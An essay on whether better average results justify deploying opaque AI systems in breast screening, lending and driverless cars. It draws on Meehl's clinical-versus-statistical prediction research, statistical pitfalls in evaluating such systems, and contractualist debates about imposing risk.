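# When Better Average Results Justify Deploying AI That Cannot Justify Its Individual Decisions

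## The decision to be made and the argument from better average results

Hospitals, banks and car companies now use AI systems for decisions that people used to make alone, such as which scans need a second look, who gets a loan and when to brake. Some of these systems make fewer or less serious errors than the people they replace. Many are also opaque, meaning that the people affected, and often the engineers who built them, cannot follow how the system gets from input to output. An organisation may therefore have good evidence that a system does well across many thousands of cases, but no satisfactory explanation for someone harmed by one of its decisions. Whether the good record is enough to justify deployment is a question for ethics, law and public policy. Psychologists were debating a version of it before the term "artificial intelligence" existed.

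### Three cases

A woman goes for routine breast screening. Software gives her mammogram a low risk score, so one radiologist looks at the images instead of the usual two, and sees no sign of cancer. Months later she finds a lump, and it is cancer. She asks why her scan got less attention than other women's. The hospital can tell her the score, but nobody can say what in the images produced it.

A man who has never missed a payment applies for a loan to buy a van. The bank's model scores him below the cut-off based on several hundred facts about him, and the bank turns him down. When he calls, the employee who answers can see only the score and the refusal.

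A driverless car hits a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked lorry. The company's engineers can replay everything the sensors recorded, and they find that the software detected him late. It had detected other pedestrians in the same light that evening, and the engineers cannot say why it was slow to detect this one.

These people have different relationships to the system. The woman came for a service meant to benefit her, the man asked for the bank's money, and the pedestrian had no dealings with the car company.

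### What "cannot be justified" may mean

All three might say that what happened to them cannot be justified. They could mean that nobody can give them a reason, that no good reason exists, or that the decision was wrong in their case even if the method behind it was sound.

In the loan case, the model may have picked up real signs of financial strain, which would be a good reason that the bank cannot retrieve. It may instead have marked the man down for a quirk of the training data unrelated to repayment, in which case no good reason exists. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives an example from driving, in which Tesla's software classified the full moon as an orange traffic light and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. The reason for that decision is easy to guess, and it is a bad one. The mammogram case may be different again. If the tumour left no trace on the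 images, an excellent radiologist with excellent reasons would also have missed it, as any method that works from incomplete evidence sometimes will.

Each complaint calls for a different remedy (a better explanation, a better model, or perhaps only help for the person harmed). With an opaque system, it is hard to tell from outside which complaint is true, and a bank that cannot retrieve its reason for a decision has no way to be sure the reason was good.

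Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that when people ask why a decision like this was made, they want a justification in terms of reasons, not only a causal explanation. A printout of every calculation the bank's computer performed would be a complete causal explanation, but it would not justify the decision.

### Why a learned model is opaque

In older software, a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody chooses the final values. The engineers can inspect any operation the finished model performs, but on Buijsman's account there are too many to survey, and a single one seldom stands for anything a person could name. The program has no line such as "irregular edge, therefore suspicious". So the engineers can't explain why a particular input gave a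 particular output. They also can't explain how the system behaves in general, which is why mistakes like the one about the moon tend to surface only in extensive testing or on the road.

Müller classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. In shallow opacity, the institution could find out its reasons but does not share them. Standard opacity is the condition just described, in which the experts cannot find out either. Deep opacity concerns what no analyst could know, such as everything that a set of personal data might one day reveal once combined with other data. It matters a good deal for privacy but less for the three cases here.

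The man on the phone to his bank cannot tell whether the opacity he faces is shallow or standard, and the bank may have an interest in his not knowing. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, share this suspicion. They argue that even technical opacity is partly a choice, because the system's designer picks the type of model, and that picking an explainable one often sacrifices little performance. If they are right, this affects the choice of comparator, the decision-maker or practice that the organisation would use instead. An opaque lending model's advantage over loan officers does not justify its opacity if a one-page scorecard performs just as well.

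### Justifying a system and justifying a decision

A case-level justification gives reasons why a particular decision about a particular person was right or acceptable. A system-level justification gives reasons for using a system at all, such as its record of errors across many cases. In the screening case, the hospital may have plenty of system-level justification but no case-level justification.

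The philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice would let a system's good record justify an individual decision even when the reason for that decision is missing. As Buijsman explains it, a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, and a single decision is justified if it comes from a just procedure, consistently applied. The standard example is the criminal trial. If a court follows fair rules and convicts an innocent person, its verdict is mistaken but still justified. Buijsman thinks the defenders of opaque AI rely on something like this, although none of them puts it in those terms.

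The trial is an awkward model for them, though. A defendant gets a lawyer, hears the evidence and can usually appeal. Most defendants would object to losing these protections even if somebody proved that the rate of wrongful convictions would stay the same, which suggests that the protections matter for more than accuracy. Buijsman cites critics who hold that people should have the chance to be heard even when the right result does not depend on it.

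### The argument in premises

The case for deploying such a system, laid out step by step, runs:

1. The system makes fewer or less serious errors than its comparator.
2. Errors are what matter to the people affected.
3. The switch takes away nothing else that anyone owes those people.
4. So the organisation may deploy the system.

The argument is strong. Rejecting a better system because it cannot explain its decisions means accepting more missed cancers or more pedestrian deaths, and the extra victims would take little comfort in knowing that a human could have explained the mistake.

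Premise 1 has to be tested by measurement, but measuring the system's own accuracy is not enough, because that does not settle how accurate people will be when they decide with its help. Premise 2 adds up errors across everyone, and the total can fall while some people suffer more errors. Anyone relying on it therefore has to ask who bears the errors and whether each exposed person could accept the risk. Premise 3 is the broadest. It fails if the organisation owes the person a reason, a way to challenge the decision or compensation for an injury, and withholds it, a problem the law already partly addresses. It also fails if the organisation has no right to make the decision, however well it makes it. Some legal writers reply with what they call the Better Decision Argument, that people have a right to the better decision whoever or whatever makes it. The word "may" in the conclusion leaves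 open how much better the system has to be and on what terms an organisation should release it.

### Meehl's question

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a professional's judgment or a formula gives better predictions from the same facts about a person. He considered only predictions with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole.

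The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees to count how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and that they left many cases undecided. By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the formula had equalled or beaten the professionals in every one.

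Grove and Meehl then had 136 studies to draw on. The formula did clearly better in 64, the clinicians did clearly better in 8, and the two performed about equally well in the other 64. (A clear advantage meant a gap roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.) In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%. Grove and Meehl concluded that using the less accurate procedure in matters this serious is unethical, a much stronger claim than that an organisation *may* use the better one.

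Equations predict better partly because they are consistent, while people weigh evidence in a roughly sensible way but apply those weights differently from case to case. Grove and Meehl describe a study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, and every equation predicted the diagnosis better than the clinician it was modeled on.

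*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a more deflationary explanation. Suppose we score each prediction p against the outcome y and judge the predictor by the average, (1/N) Σ S(p, y), over all N people. People with identical recorded data get the same prediction, so the best prediction for them depends only on how often the outcome occurs in their group. If a hundred loan applicants have identical files and seventy of them would default, a formula that predicts default for all hundred is right seventy times. A loan officer who sees the same files and picks thirty people to trust will be right about fifty-eight times on average. The formula scores better, but a bank that follows it turns away thirty people who would have repaid.

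So if the future resembles the past, statistical rules win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge by averages. Seventy years of studies therefore support premise 1 but assume premise 2, and they cannot show that the average is the right thing to count. Recht still thinks the rules are useful as aids to decision.

### Averages and the single person

The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected to this approach in 1942. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his chances depend on the pattern of his own life. Grove and Meehl reply with two examples. In the first, a patient asks how often an operation kills people, and the doctor tells her that she is unique and should not worry about statistics. In the second, a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette may choose between a revolver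 with one live round and a revolver with five. The odds matter to him even though he will pull the trigger only once.

These replies seem to refute the claim that averages tell us nothing about individuals. But the patient and the prisoner are both choosing for themselves, before they know the outcome. Neither example shows what a hospital should say to someone afterwards, or when one party may choose the revolver for another.

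Many accepted practices rest on aggregate evidence. Insurers price policies from tables. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody understands how. The ethicist Alex John London has used this precedent to defend opaque medical AI. The comparison is only partly fair, because a doctor who cannot explain how a drug works can still say why this patient is getting it (the patient has the disease, and the drug helped people like her), and the patient can decline. The woman at the screening clinic might get a similar explanation and choice, but the pedestrian gets neither.

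Meehl raised the hardest case for his own side, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and then we learn that he has broken his leg. Obviously we should overrule the formula. Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians make such exceptions far too often. If the exceptions were mostly right, clinicians would beat the formula overall, and they do not. Grove and Meehl concede that clinicians' ordinary inconsistency in other cases could be hiding the benefit of good exceptions, and they knew of no study that had separated the two effects.

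Opacity makes that problem worse. A parole officer could read Burgess's 21 factors and see that a new fact was not among them. A radiologist who notices an old surgical scar has no such list to check, so cannot tell whether the software has already taken the scar into account.

In Meehl's day, the human was more opaque than the formula. Recht describes clinical judgments, in Meehl's sense, as ones that clinicians cannot cleanly explain, whereas anyone could check a tally of 21 factors. Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* defended similarly simple formulas, whose weights are not statistically optimal. Premise 3 hardly came up because choosing the formula didn't mean giving up an explanation, but it does come up with a deep neural network.

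The accuracy advantage is not universal either. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies comparing doctors' prognoses with those of prediction models. The models had a median score of 0.73 for ranking patients by risk and the doctors 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors, and 58 showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks were closer to the actual rates of the outcome, but only four studies compared this. Of the 41 studies, 39 had a high risk of bias.

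So a hospital cannot rely on the general literature alone for premise 1. Grove and Meehl thought a local check was easy, since a clerk could tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That may be enough for parole, where failures are common. But cancers in a screening programme and deaths on the road are so rare that we would learn almost nothing from a few hundred cases.

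## Checking that the system really is better on average

Before counting errors to test Premise 1, someone has to decide what to compare the system with and which errors matter. The organisation then needs enough cases from the version it will run, in the place where it will run it. Whenever the software changes, the organisation needs new cases. A mistake at any of these steps can undermine a claim of better results, even if nobody means to mislead.

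### Choosing the comparator

Evaluators can easily compare a system with something weaker than the practice it would replace. In the United States one person usually reads each screening mammogram, while most other countries use two, as Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Software that outperforms a single radiologist may therefore clearly improve results at an American clinic but not at a British one, where two people read each mammogram.

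The hospital also has to define "the system". A review of published studies, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, lists several ways to use such software. It can replace one of two radiologists, with another specialist settling disagreements, or it can mark suspicious areas for a radiologist who makes the decision. It can also clear the lowest-risk scans with no human reading, and in some designs it recalls the highest-risk women by itself. The same software will produce different errors in each arrangement, so the useful comparison is between two complete ways of working. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a similar choice at a Chinese lender, which let its model decide alone until 2023 and then brought staff back to decide with the model's advice. If that lender considers full automation again, it will have to compare the model alone with staff using the model, who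 may be harder to outperform than a loan officer working unaided.

In driving, the difficulty is choosing which human drivers to compare the system with. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones, because this measures the effect on the roads as they are. That seems right for the pedestrian in the earlier example, since any of those people could have been driving the car he met. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi might prefer a comparison with sober professional drivers, but there are no public mileage data for one. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the average car explains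 little of the gap.

A fair comparison must also define a crash the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. American rules make driverless-car companies report any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians and people on two wheels, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers report much less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that about a third of injury crashes and most crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. Comparing the raw counts would therefore exaggerate how often driverless cars crash relative to human drivers.

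Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this mismatch by reading the description of each incident in the federally required reports on highly automated vehicles and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Their study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. They judged that 22% of the crash involvements were or might have been police-reportable, and two thirds of those happened with no human driving. They then compared the rate of such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same areas and years, and found that Waymo's was 68% lower.

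Those judgement calls could have gone either way, and the researchers relied on Waymo for mileage figures and descriptions of its own crashes. But the most likely bias works against Waymo, because the coders imagined a reasonable person who reports a crash, while many real drivers don't report theirs, so the human rate is probably too low. The types of crash are also consistent with more careful driving. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, and a careful driver has more control over hitting the vehicle ahead than over being hit from behind.

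Waymo's analysis avoids most of the judgement calls by concentrating on crashes bad enough to hurt someone or set off an airbag. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes an upward correction for crashes that people don't report. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its list of crashes so that others can check the calculations. The insurers' institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*.

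Crash rates are also comparable only if they count the same thing. A company counts how many of its own driverless vehicles crash, while national statistics often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Waymo illustrates the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing the fleet's rate directly with the national one would therefore make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

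### Choosing which errors to count

The same system can look mediocre or excellent depending on what the evaluators count as a miss. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's mammography software on scans from 115,973 women whom Britain's National Health Service had screened in 2015 and 2016. Of all the cancers that came to light within 39 months, the software caught 54%, and the first radiologist to read each scan caught 44%. Of the cancers that the original screening had found, the software caught 91%. The 91% figure can't be used to compare the software with people, because it leaves out every cancer that the original screening missed.

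This problem is worse in credit. A lender can mistakenly lend to someone who defaults or refuse someone who would have repaid. Only the first mistake appears in its accounts, because a person without a loan has nothing to repay. The bank's records therefore can't show whether the man who wanted a van would have made every payment.

The missing outcomes also spoil the comparison between a new model and the loan officers it would replace. Suppose the officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those defaulted. The bank runs its new model on the same 1,000 files, and the model also picks 600 people, 500 of whom the officers had approved. Of these 500, 40 defaulted, so the other 20 defaults were among the 100 borrowers the model would have rejected, and rejecting them looks like an improvement. But the model would have replaced them with 100 people the officers refused, and nobody knows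 how many of those would have defaulted. The model does better than the officers only if that number is below 20.

More careful study of the old records cannot settle this. The bank can lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, which costs money. Or it can guess from similar applicants whom it did approve, which assumes that the officers never refused anyone for a good reason missing from the file. (Screening studies that reuse old scans have a milder form of the same trouble. When software flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared at the time, there was no biopsy, so the evaluators have to look for a cancer that appeared later.)

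Even among loans that go ahead, "better" could mean more profit, fewer defaults or borrowers who end up better off. A lender can achieve either of the first two without doing borrowers much good. It can cut defaults by turning away anyone slightly risky, including many people who would have repaid, and it can raise profits by charging more to people who will struggle but pay.

Another paper called *Rise of the Machines* (2025), by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, reports a large experiment in American car lending in which two of these outcomes improved and the third remained unclear. In 2013 a big lender launched an automated underwriting system and kept its human underwriters working alongside it. A random draw decided whether the system or a human handled each application. The roughly 2 million applications in the experiment led to 140,000 loans. The system's loans earned 10.2%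 more profit, and borrowers were 6.8% less likely to default on them.

This is strong evidence that the lender gained, since the random draw rules out the machine having got easier applicants. It is less clear that borrowers gained. Defaults fell by 1.6 percentage points, from about 23.5%, and avoiding default spares a borrower a good deal of misery. But Jansen and colleagues also found that the machine charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, or about $66 a year on a balance of $15,000. And roughly 1.86 million applications ended without a loan from this company, either because it refused them or because another lender won the business. Randomising the applications does not reveal how many of the refused people would have repaid.

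The experiment also shows how much the result can depend on the comparator. On simple, low-risk loans, the humans and the machine performed about equally well. The machine's lead was especially large on loans just below 125% of the car's value, the level above which the company restricted risky loans. Human underwriters, who wanted to win deals, tended to bunch risky loans right under that limit. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the humans'. The company might have achieved some of that gain more cheaply by changing what it rewarded its staff for.

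The machine was a regression equation, according to the supplement by Jansen, Shams and Nguyen, and the humans worked from tiered guidelines. So the experiment supports automating these decisions, but it does not support using an opaque model to make them.

### Getting enough cases

Ordinary crashes are common enough to measure. Carscoops reports that the insurers' study included 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. With that many crashes, chance alone could move the 68% figure to between about 59% and 75%. Deaths are harder to measure because they are much rarer. An often-quoted figure for American roads is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

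Suppose a driverless fleet has had no deaths at all. How far must it drive before we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below the human one? If deaths happen independently at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). We want that chance to be no more than 5% for a fleet that is only as safe as human drivers:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, which gives m = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

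With r at 1.2 per 100 million, m comes to about 250 million miles.

The human rate has fallen since, so the fleet needs more miles to show that it is better. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 the year before, which raises the requirement to about 272 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million would fall just short even with a perfect record. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a provisional rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require about 303 million miles, though a single quarter is a weak basis for a standard.

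Each death raises the number of miles required. At the 2025 rate, a fleet with one death needs about 431 million miles, and a fleet with three needs about 705 million. A good system can also easily fail the zero-death test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 272 million miles without a death. It would need about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was any safer than they are.

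These calculations give only the scale of the problem. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, which Waymo's figures leave out, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. A proper test would use a rate for the same city streets.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It does report crashes in which somebody was killed or seriously injured, whoever was at fault. It had 55 fewer of these than it would expect from human drivers, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. So at most about three of these crashes were fatal.

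A gap between 58 and 3 is far too wide to be luck. It is also good evidence about deaths, provided that the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for driverless cars and human drivers. That is plausible, since speeding and drunk driving cause many deaths and the software does neither. But it is still an assumption, and a rare software failure at high speed could make it false. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations add some evidence about deaths, but they can include only the dangers that somebody thought to model.

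Breast screening has the same difficulty in a milder form. The misses that matter most are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next round of screening. Fewer than two women in a thousand have one, so the Swedish MASAI trial needed 105,934 women. Half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, AI software gave each scan a risk score, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported the main result, which was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about one fewer for every 4,800 women screened.

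That difference could easily be chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether screening with AI was worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%, rather than whether it was better. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI method passed because even an 18% increase is within the 20% margin.

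The 20% margin doesn't follow from statistical theory. On the trial's figures, a 20% rise in interval cancers would mean one extra case for about every 2,800 women. Whether a health service should risk that depends on what it gets in return. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% cut in the work of reading scans, which could matter a great deal where radiologists are scarce.

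The trial's evidence that AI was better comes from sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms.

The higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit to women, however. The percentages imply that screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while the number of interval cancers fell only from 93 to 82. Most of the 76 extra cancers therefore would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have been found at a later round, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused any trouble, and finding those did not help the women. Encouragingly, fewer of the interval cancers were large with AI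 (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the numbers are small, and the researchers present these differences only as description.

### Testing the version and setting in use

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The woman with the missed tumour got the kind of screening that MASAI tested. If her hospital let the software clear low-risk scans alone, it could not cite MASAI as evidence that this was safe.

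Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, have tested that further step on 31,301 women. The software cleared about two thirds of the scans by itself, and radiologists read the rest with its help. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection rose by 15%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and that recalls rose by nearly as much. Because of the rise in recalls, the new method failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that outcome. Every scan also went through ordinary double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone. That was responsible, but the study's main results are detection and recall rates, and a hospital would still want to know about interval cancers among women whose scans no human had seen.

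How much work a system can safely take over also depends on which patients it sees. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of software that clears chest X-rays by itself, reports an average sensitivity of 97.8%. But the share of X-rays the software cleared ranged from 15% in one study to 99.8% in another. Most of that spread came from whether the researchers sampled an ordinary population or a group already likely to be ill.

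A setting can also change while the software stays the same. After their test on the old scans, Kelly and colleagues installed the Google software at 12 London screening sites in 2023, where it ran without affecting anyone's care. It had flagged 6.5% of women for recall on the old scans. At the two services that ran the London sites, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3%, two to three times as many as the first human reader recalled. The software still ranked scans from least to most suspicious as well as before, but the cut-off that the team had chosen from the 2016 data was wrong for 2023. They reset it after about two weeks, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

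There was a sign of this in the old data, where scans from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine had a recall rate of 10.9%, against 6.3% for the older model. Still, a hospital that relied on the overall results and switched the software on would have called back hundreds of healthy women. Running the system first without acting on its output is an easy way to find this problem.

Driving results vary by place too, and the two main studies disagree about where Waymo does best. Carscoops reports that in the insurers' study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, partly because the sample was small. In Waymo's own analysis, San Francisco had the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%, and Los Angeles had the smallest, at 65%.

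The studies cover different years and count different crashes, which may be enough to explain the reversal. Under-reporting could also contribute, and Waymo notes that it may vary by place. If few minor crashes in San Francisco reach police records, human drivers there will look safer than they are in a study of police-reportable crashes, while a study of injuries will be less affected. A city official should therefore not rely heavily on any single city's percentage, although nearly all of them are in the same direction. Neither study is much help to a city with hard winters, because none of the cities where Waymo has built up its record gets much snow. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, so it cannot support a decision about freeways.

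### Repeating the check after updates

MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and the figures for interval cancers came out more than three years later. They could not have come out much sooner, because the researchers had to wait two years to see which women developed cancer. But a hospital that buys such software today may well get a newer version than the one tested in the trial. Loan defaults also take time to appear. In the underwriting experiment, the gap in defaults near the 125% cut-off was invisible after one year and large after three.

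Some signals are quicker, such as the recall rate, which alerted the London team within a fortnight, but they are noisy. Kelly and colleagues saw large weekly swings in both the software's results and the radiologists', and screening detected only 73 cancers in 9,266 cases. A single clinic would struggle to tell whether its system was deteriorating or it had just had an unusual month.

People also have to record errors the same way over time. Federal reporting rules for driverless cars changed in June 2025, according to Waymo's release notes (2025), and a change in what companies must report can look like a change in how the cars drive. Teoh and colleagues warn that their method will not scale as fleets grow, because someone has to read every incident description. Their study, the best independent check on Waymo's figures, may therefore be hard to repeat.

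Waymo pools its 271 million miles from many software releases because each release has too few on its own. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the cars have reduced injuries so far. But a regulator deciding about the cars now on the road can rely on the pooled record only if the current release is at least as good as the earlier ones. Waymo tests each new release against set criteria before using it. Passing is a reason to expect few crashes, but only the release's own driving record can confirm that.

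At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's fleet should have about 10 in 15 million miles. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 20, which is roughly when a standard statistical test would probably detect the change. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the company could discover such an update within weeks, after about ten extra injury crashes. An update that doubled the death rate without changing the injury rate could go unnoticed for years.

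## Testing whether each person exposed could accept the risk

Suppose a town has done all this checking and the answer is clear. It has a million residents, and human drivers kill 100 of them a year. A fleet of driverless cars would kill 20. Fifteen of those 20 would have died under human drivers too, but the other five, the newly harmed, would die because the town switched. The switch would also save 85 people, for a net gain of 80 lives a year.

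Nobody will ever learn who the five are. At the end of the year the town can list its 20 dead, but it would have to run the same year again with human drivers to pick out the five. All 20 families can suspect that the old system would have spared their relative, and each has a one in four chance of being right. The 85 people the switch saved don't know that it saved them.

### Adding up the deaths

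A consequentialist, who judges an action by its results, would tell the town to switch quickly, because each year of delay means 80 more deaths. On this view, the five deaths are as bad as any others, but saving 85 people outweighs them.

The usual objection is that the five get nothing out of the 85 rescues. Someone who has a tooth out to avoid worse pain later benefits from the suffering, but a person who dies does not benefit from another's survival. *So severe and close restraint* describes this as a standard complaint against cost-benefit analysis. The complaint is that, by adding up everyone's gains and losses, officials can sacrifice some people's interests for the greater benefit of others, and then have no justification to offer the people who lose. Philosophers say such officials ignore the separateness of persons. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates this separateness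 with C. S. Lewis's remark that if two people in a room each have a toothache, neither suffers two toothaches.

This is convincing when the harms on one side are small. Most people would save one woman from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. But the town has deaths on both sides. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes three views. Under Full Aggregation, harms always add up, so enough headaches outweigh a death. Under No Aggregation, they never do, so we can't even say that a million people's broken left legs matter more than one person's two broken legs. Under Partial Aggregation, harms add up only when they are roughly comparable to those on the other side, so enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but headaches can't. The town can switch under either Full or Partial Aggregation.

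That still leaves the town with nothing to tell the five except that they were outnumbered.

### Judging by each person's prospects

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out contractualism in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Under this view, an act is right only if it follows principles that no affected person could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so a group can't combine its small complaints to outweigh one person's large one. No one can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would give somebody a stronger complaint.

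On the ex ante view, a person who might die in traffic can complain only about her prospects at the time of the decision. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) recommends this view, and *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) develops it. If the danger falls evenly on everyone, each resident's yearly chance of dying on the road drops from 100 to 20 in a million. Everyone's prospects improve, including those of the five, so nobody has a complaint.

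Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, suspects that many contractualist principles are just aggregation under another name. Frick tries to show the difference with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government acts, and the government can produce only one vaccine.

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each of them with one permanently paralysed leg.
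- The chancy vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
- The selective vaccine cures 999,000 children completely but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

About 1,000 children die with either the chancy or the selective vaccine. Frick nevertheless thinks the chancy one is the best of the three and the selective one is the worst. He argues by taking one child at a time. Rüger puts numbers on it by scoring full health as 10, death as 0 and life with a paralysed leg as 8. A child called Ann can then expect:

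paralysing vaccine: 8

chancy vaccine: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick the chancy vaccine. The same is true for every other child, so the government can tell the parents of a child who died that it did what was best for that child on the evidence it had. If it had chosen the selective vaccine, it could not say this to the parents of the 1,000 children whom that vaccine was never going to help.

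Grove and Meehl's revolver example left open when one party may choose the revolver for another. By Frick's argument, we may do so when each person's own interests support that choice.

This argument works only if the people who bear the risk also benefit. The people in the town do, but borrowers may not, because a lender can keep most of the gain from a better model. The American underwriting experiment left it unclear whether borrowers gained, so we don't know whether an applicant who had not yet learned how the machine would score him would have wanted it to decide.

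Scanlon first rejected the ex ante view because it seems to allow some horrible rules. Suppose a country picks a few people at random and forces them to undergo painful, dangerous medical experiments. If the research is useful enough, the rule improves everyone's prospects. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes Frick's reply, which breaks the procedure into stages and asks whether each voluntary act is justifiable to everyone when someone performs it. Drawing lots might pass this test, but experimenting on a woman who lost the draw does not, because by then she has far more than a tiny chance of harm. James thinks the issue here is how much a person's control over her own body weighs against saving lives, rather than the odds.

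Most of what the town does would pass the test. When it approves the fleet, and when a car sets off in the morning, nobody knows whom the car will hit, if anyone. But suppose the engineers discover after six months that the cars often fail to detect people in wheelchairs. Each further day of driving is a new act, and wheelchair users' prospects may now be worse than they would be with human drivers. The town can't justify the continued driving to them by saying that everyone's odds looked the same when it approved the fleet.

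On Frick's view, an operator cannot keep its justification by never looking for such flaws, because we may rely on the general odds only where finding out more would be a greater burden than anyone could fairly demand. The operator of an opaque system cannot find these flaws by reading the model, so it has to test for them.

### Judging by what happens to each person

The alternative, the ex post view, bases each person's complaint on what actually happens to her. Scanlon held this view in 1998 but has since changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article. On this view, a pedestrian killed by the fleet has a complaint about dying, and the low probability of her death does not weaken it.

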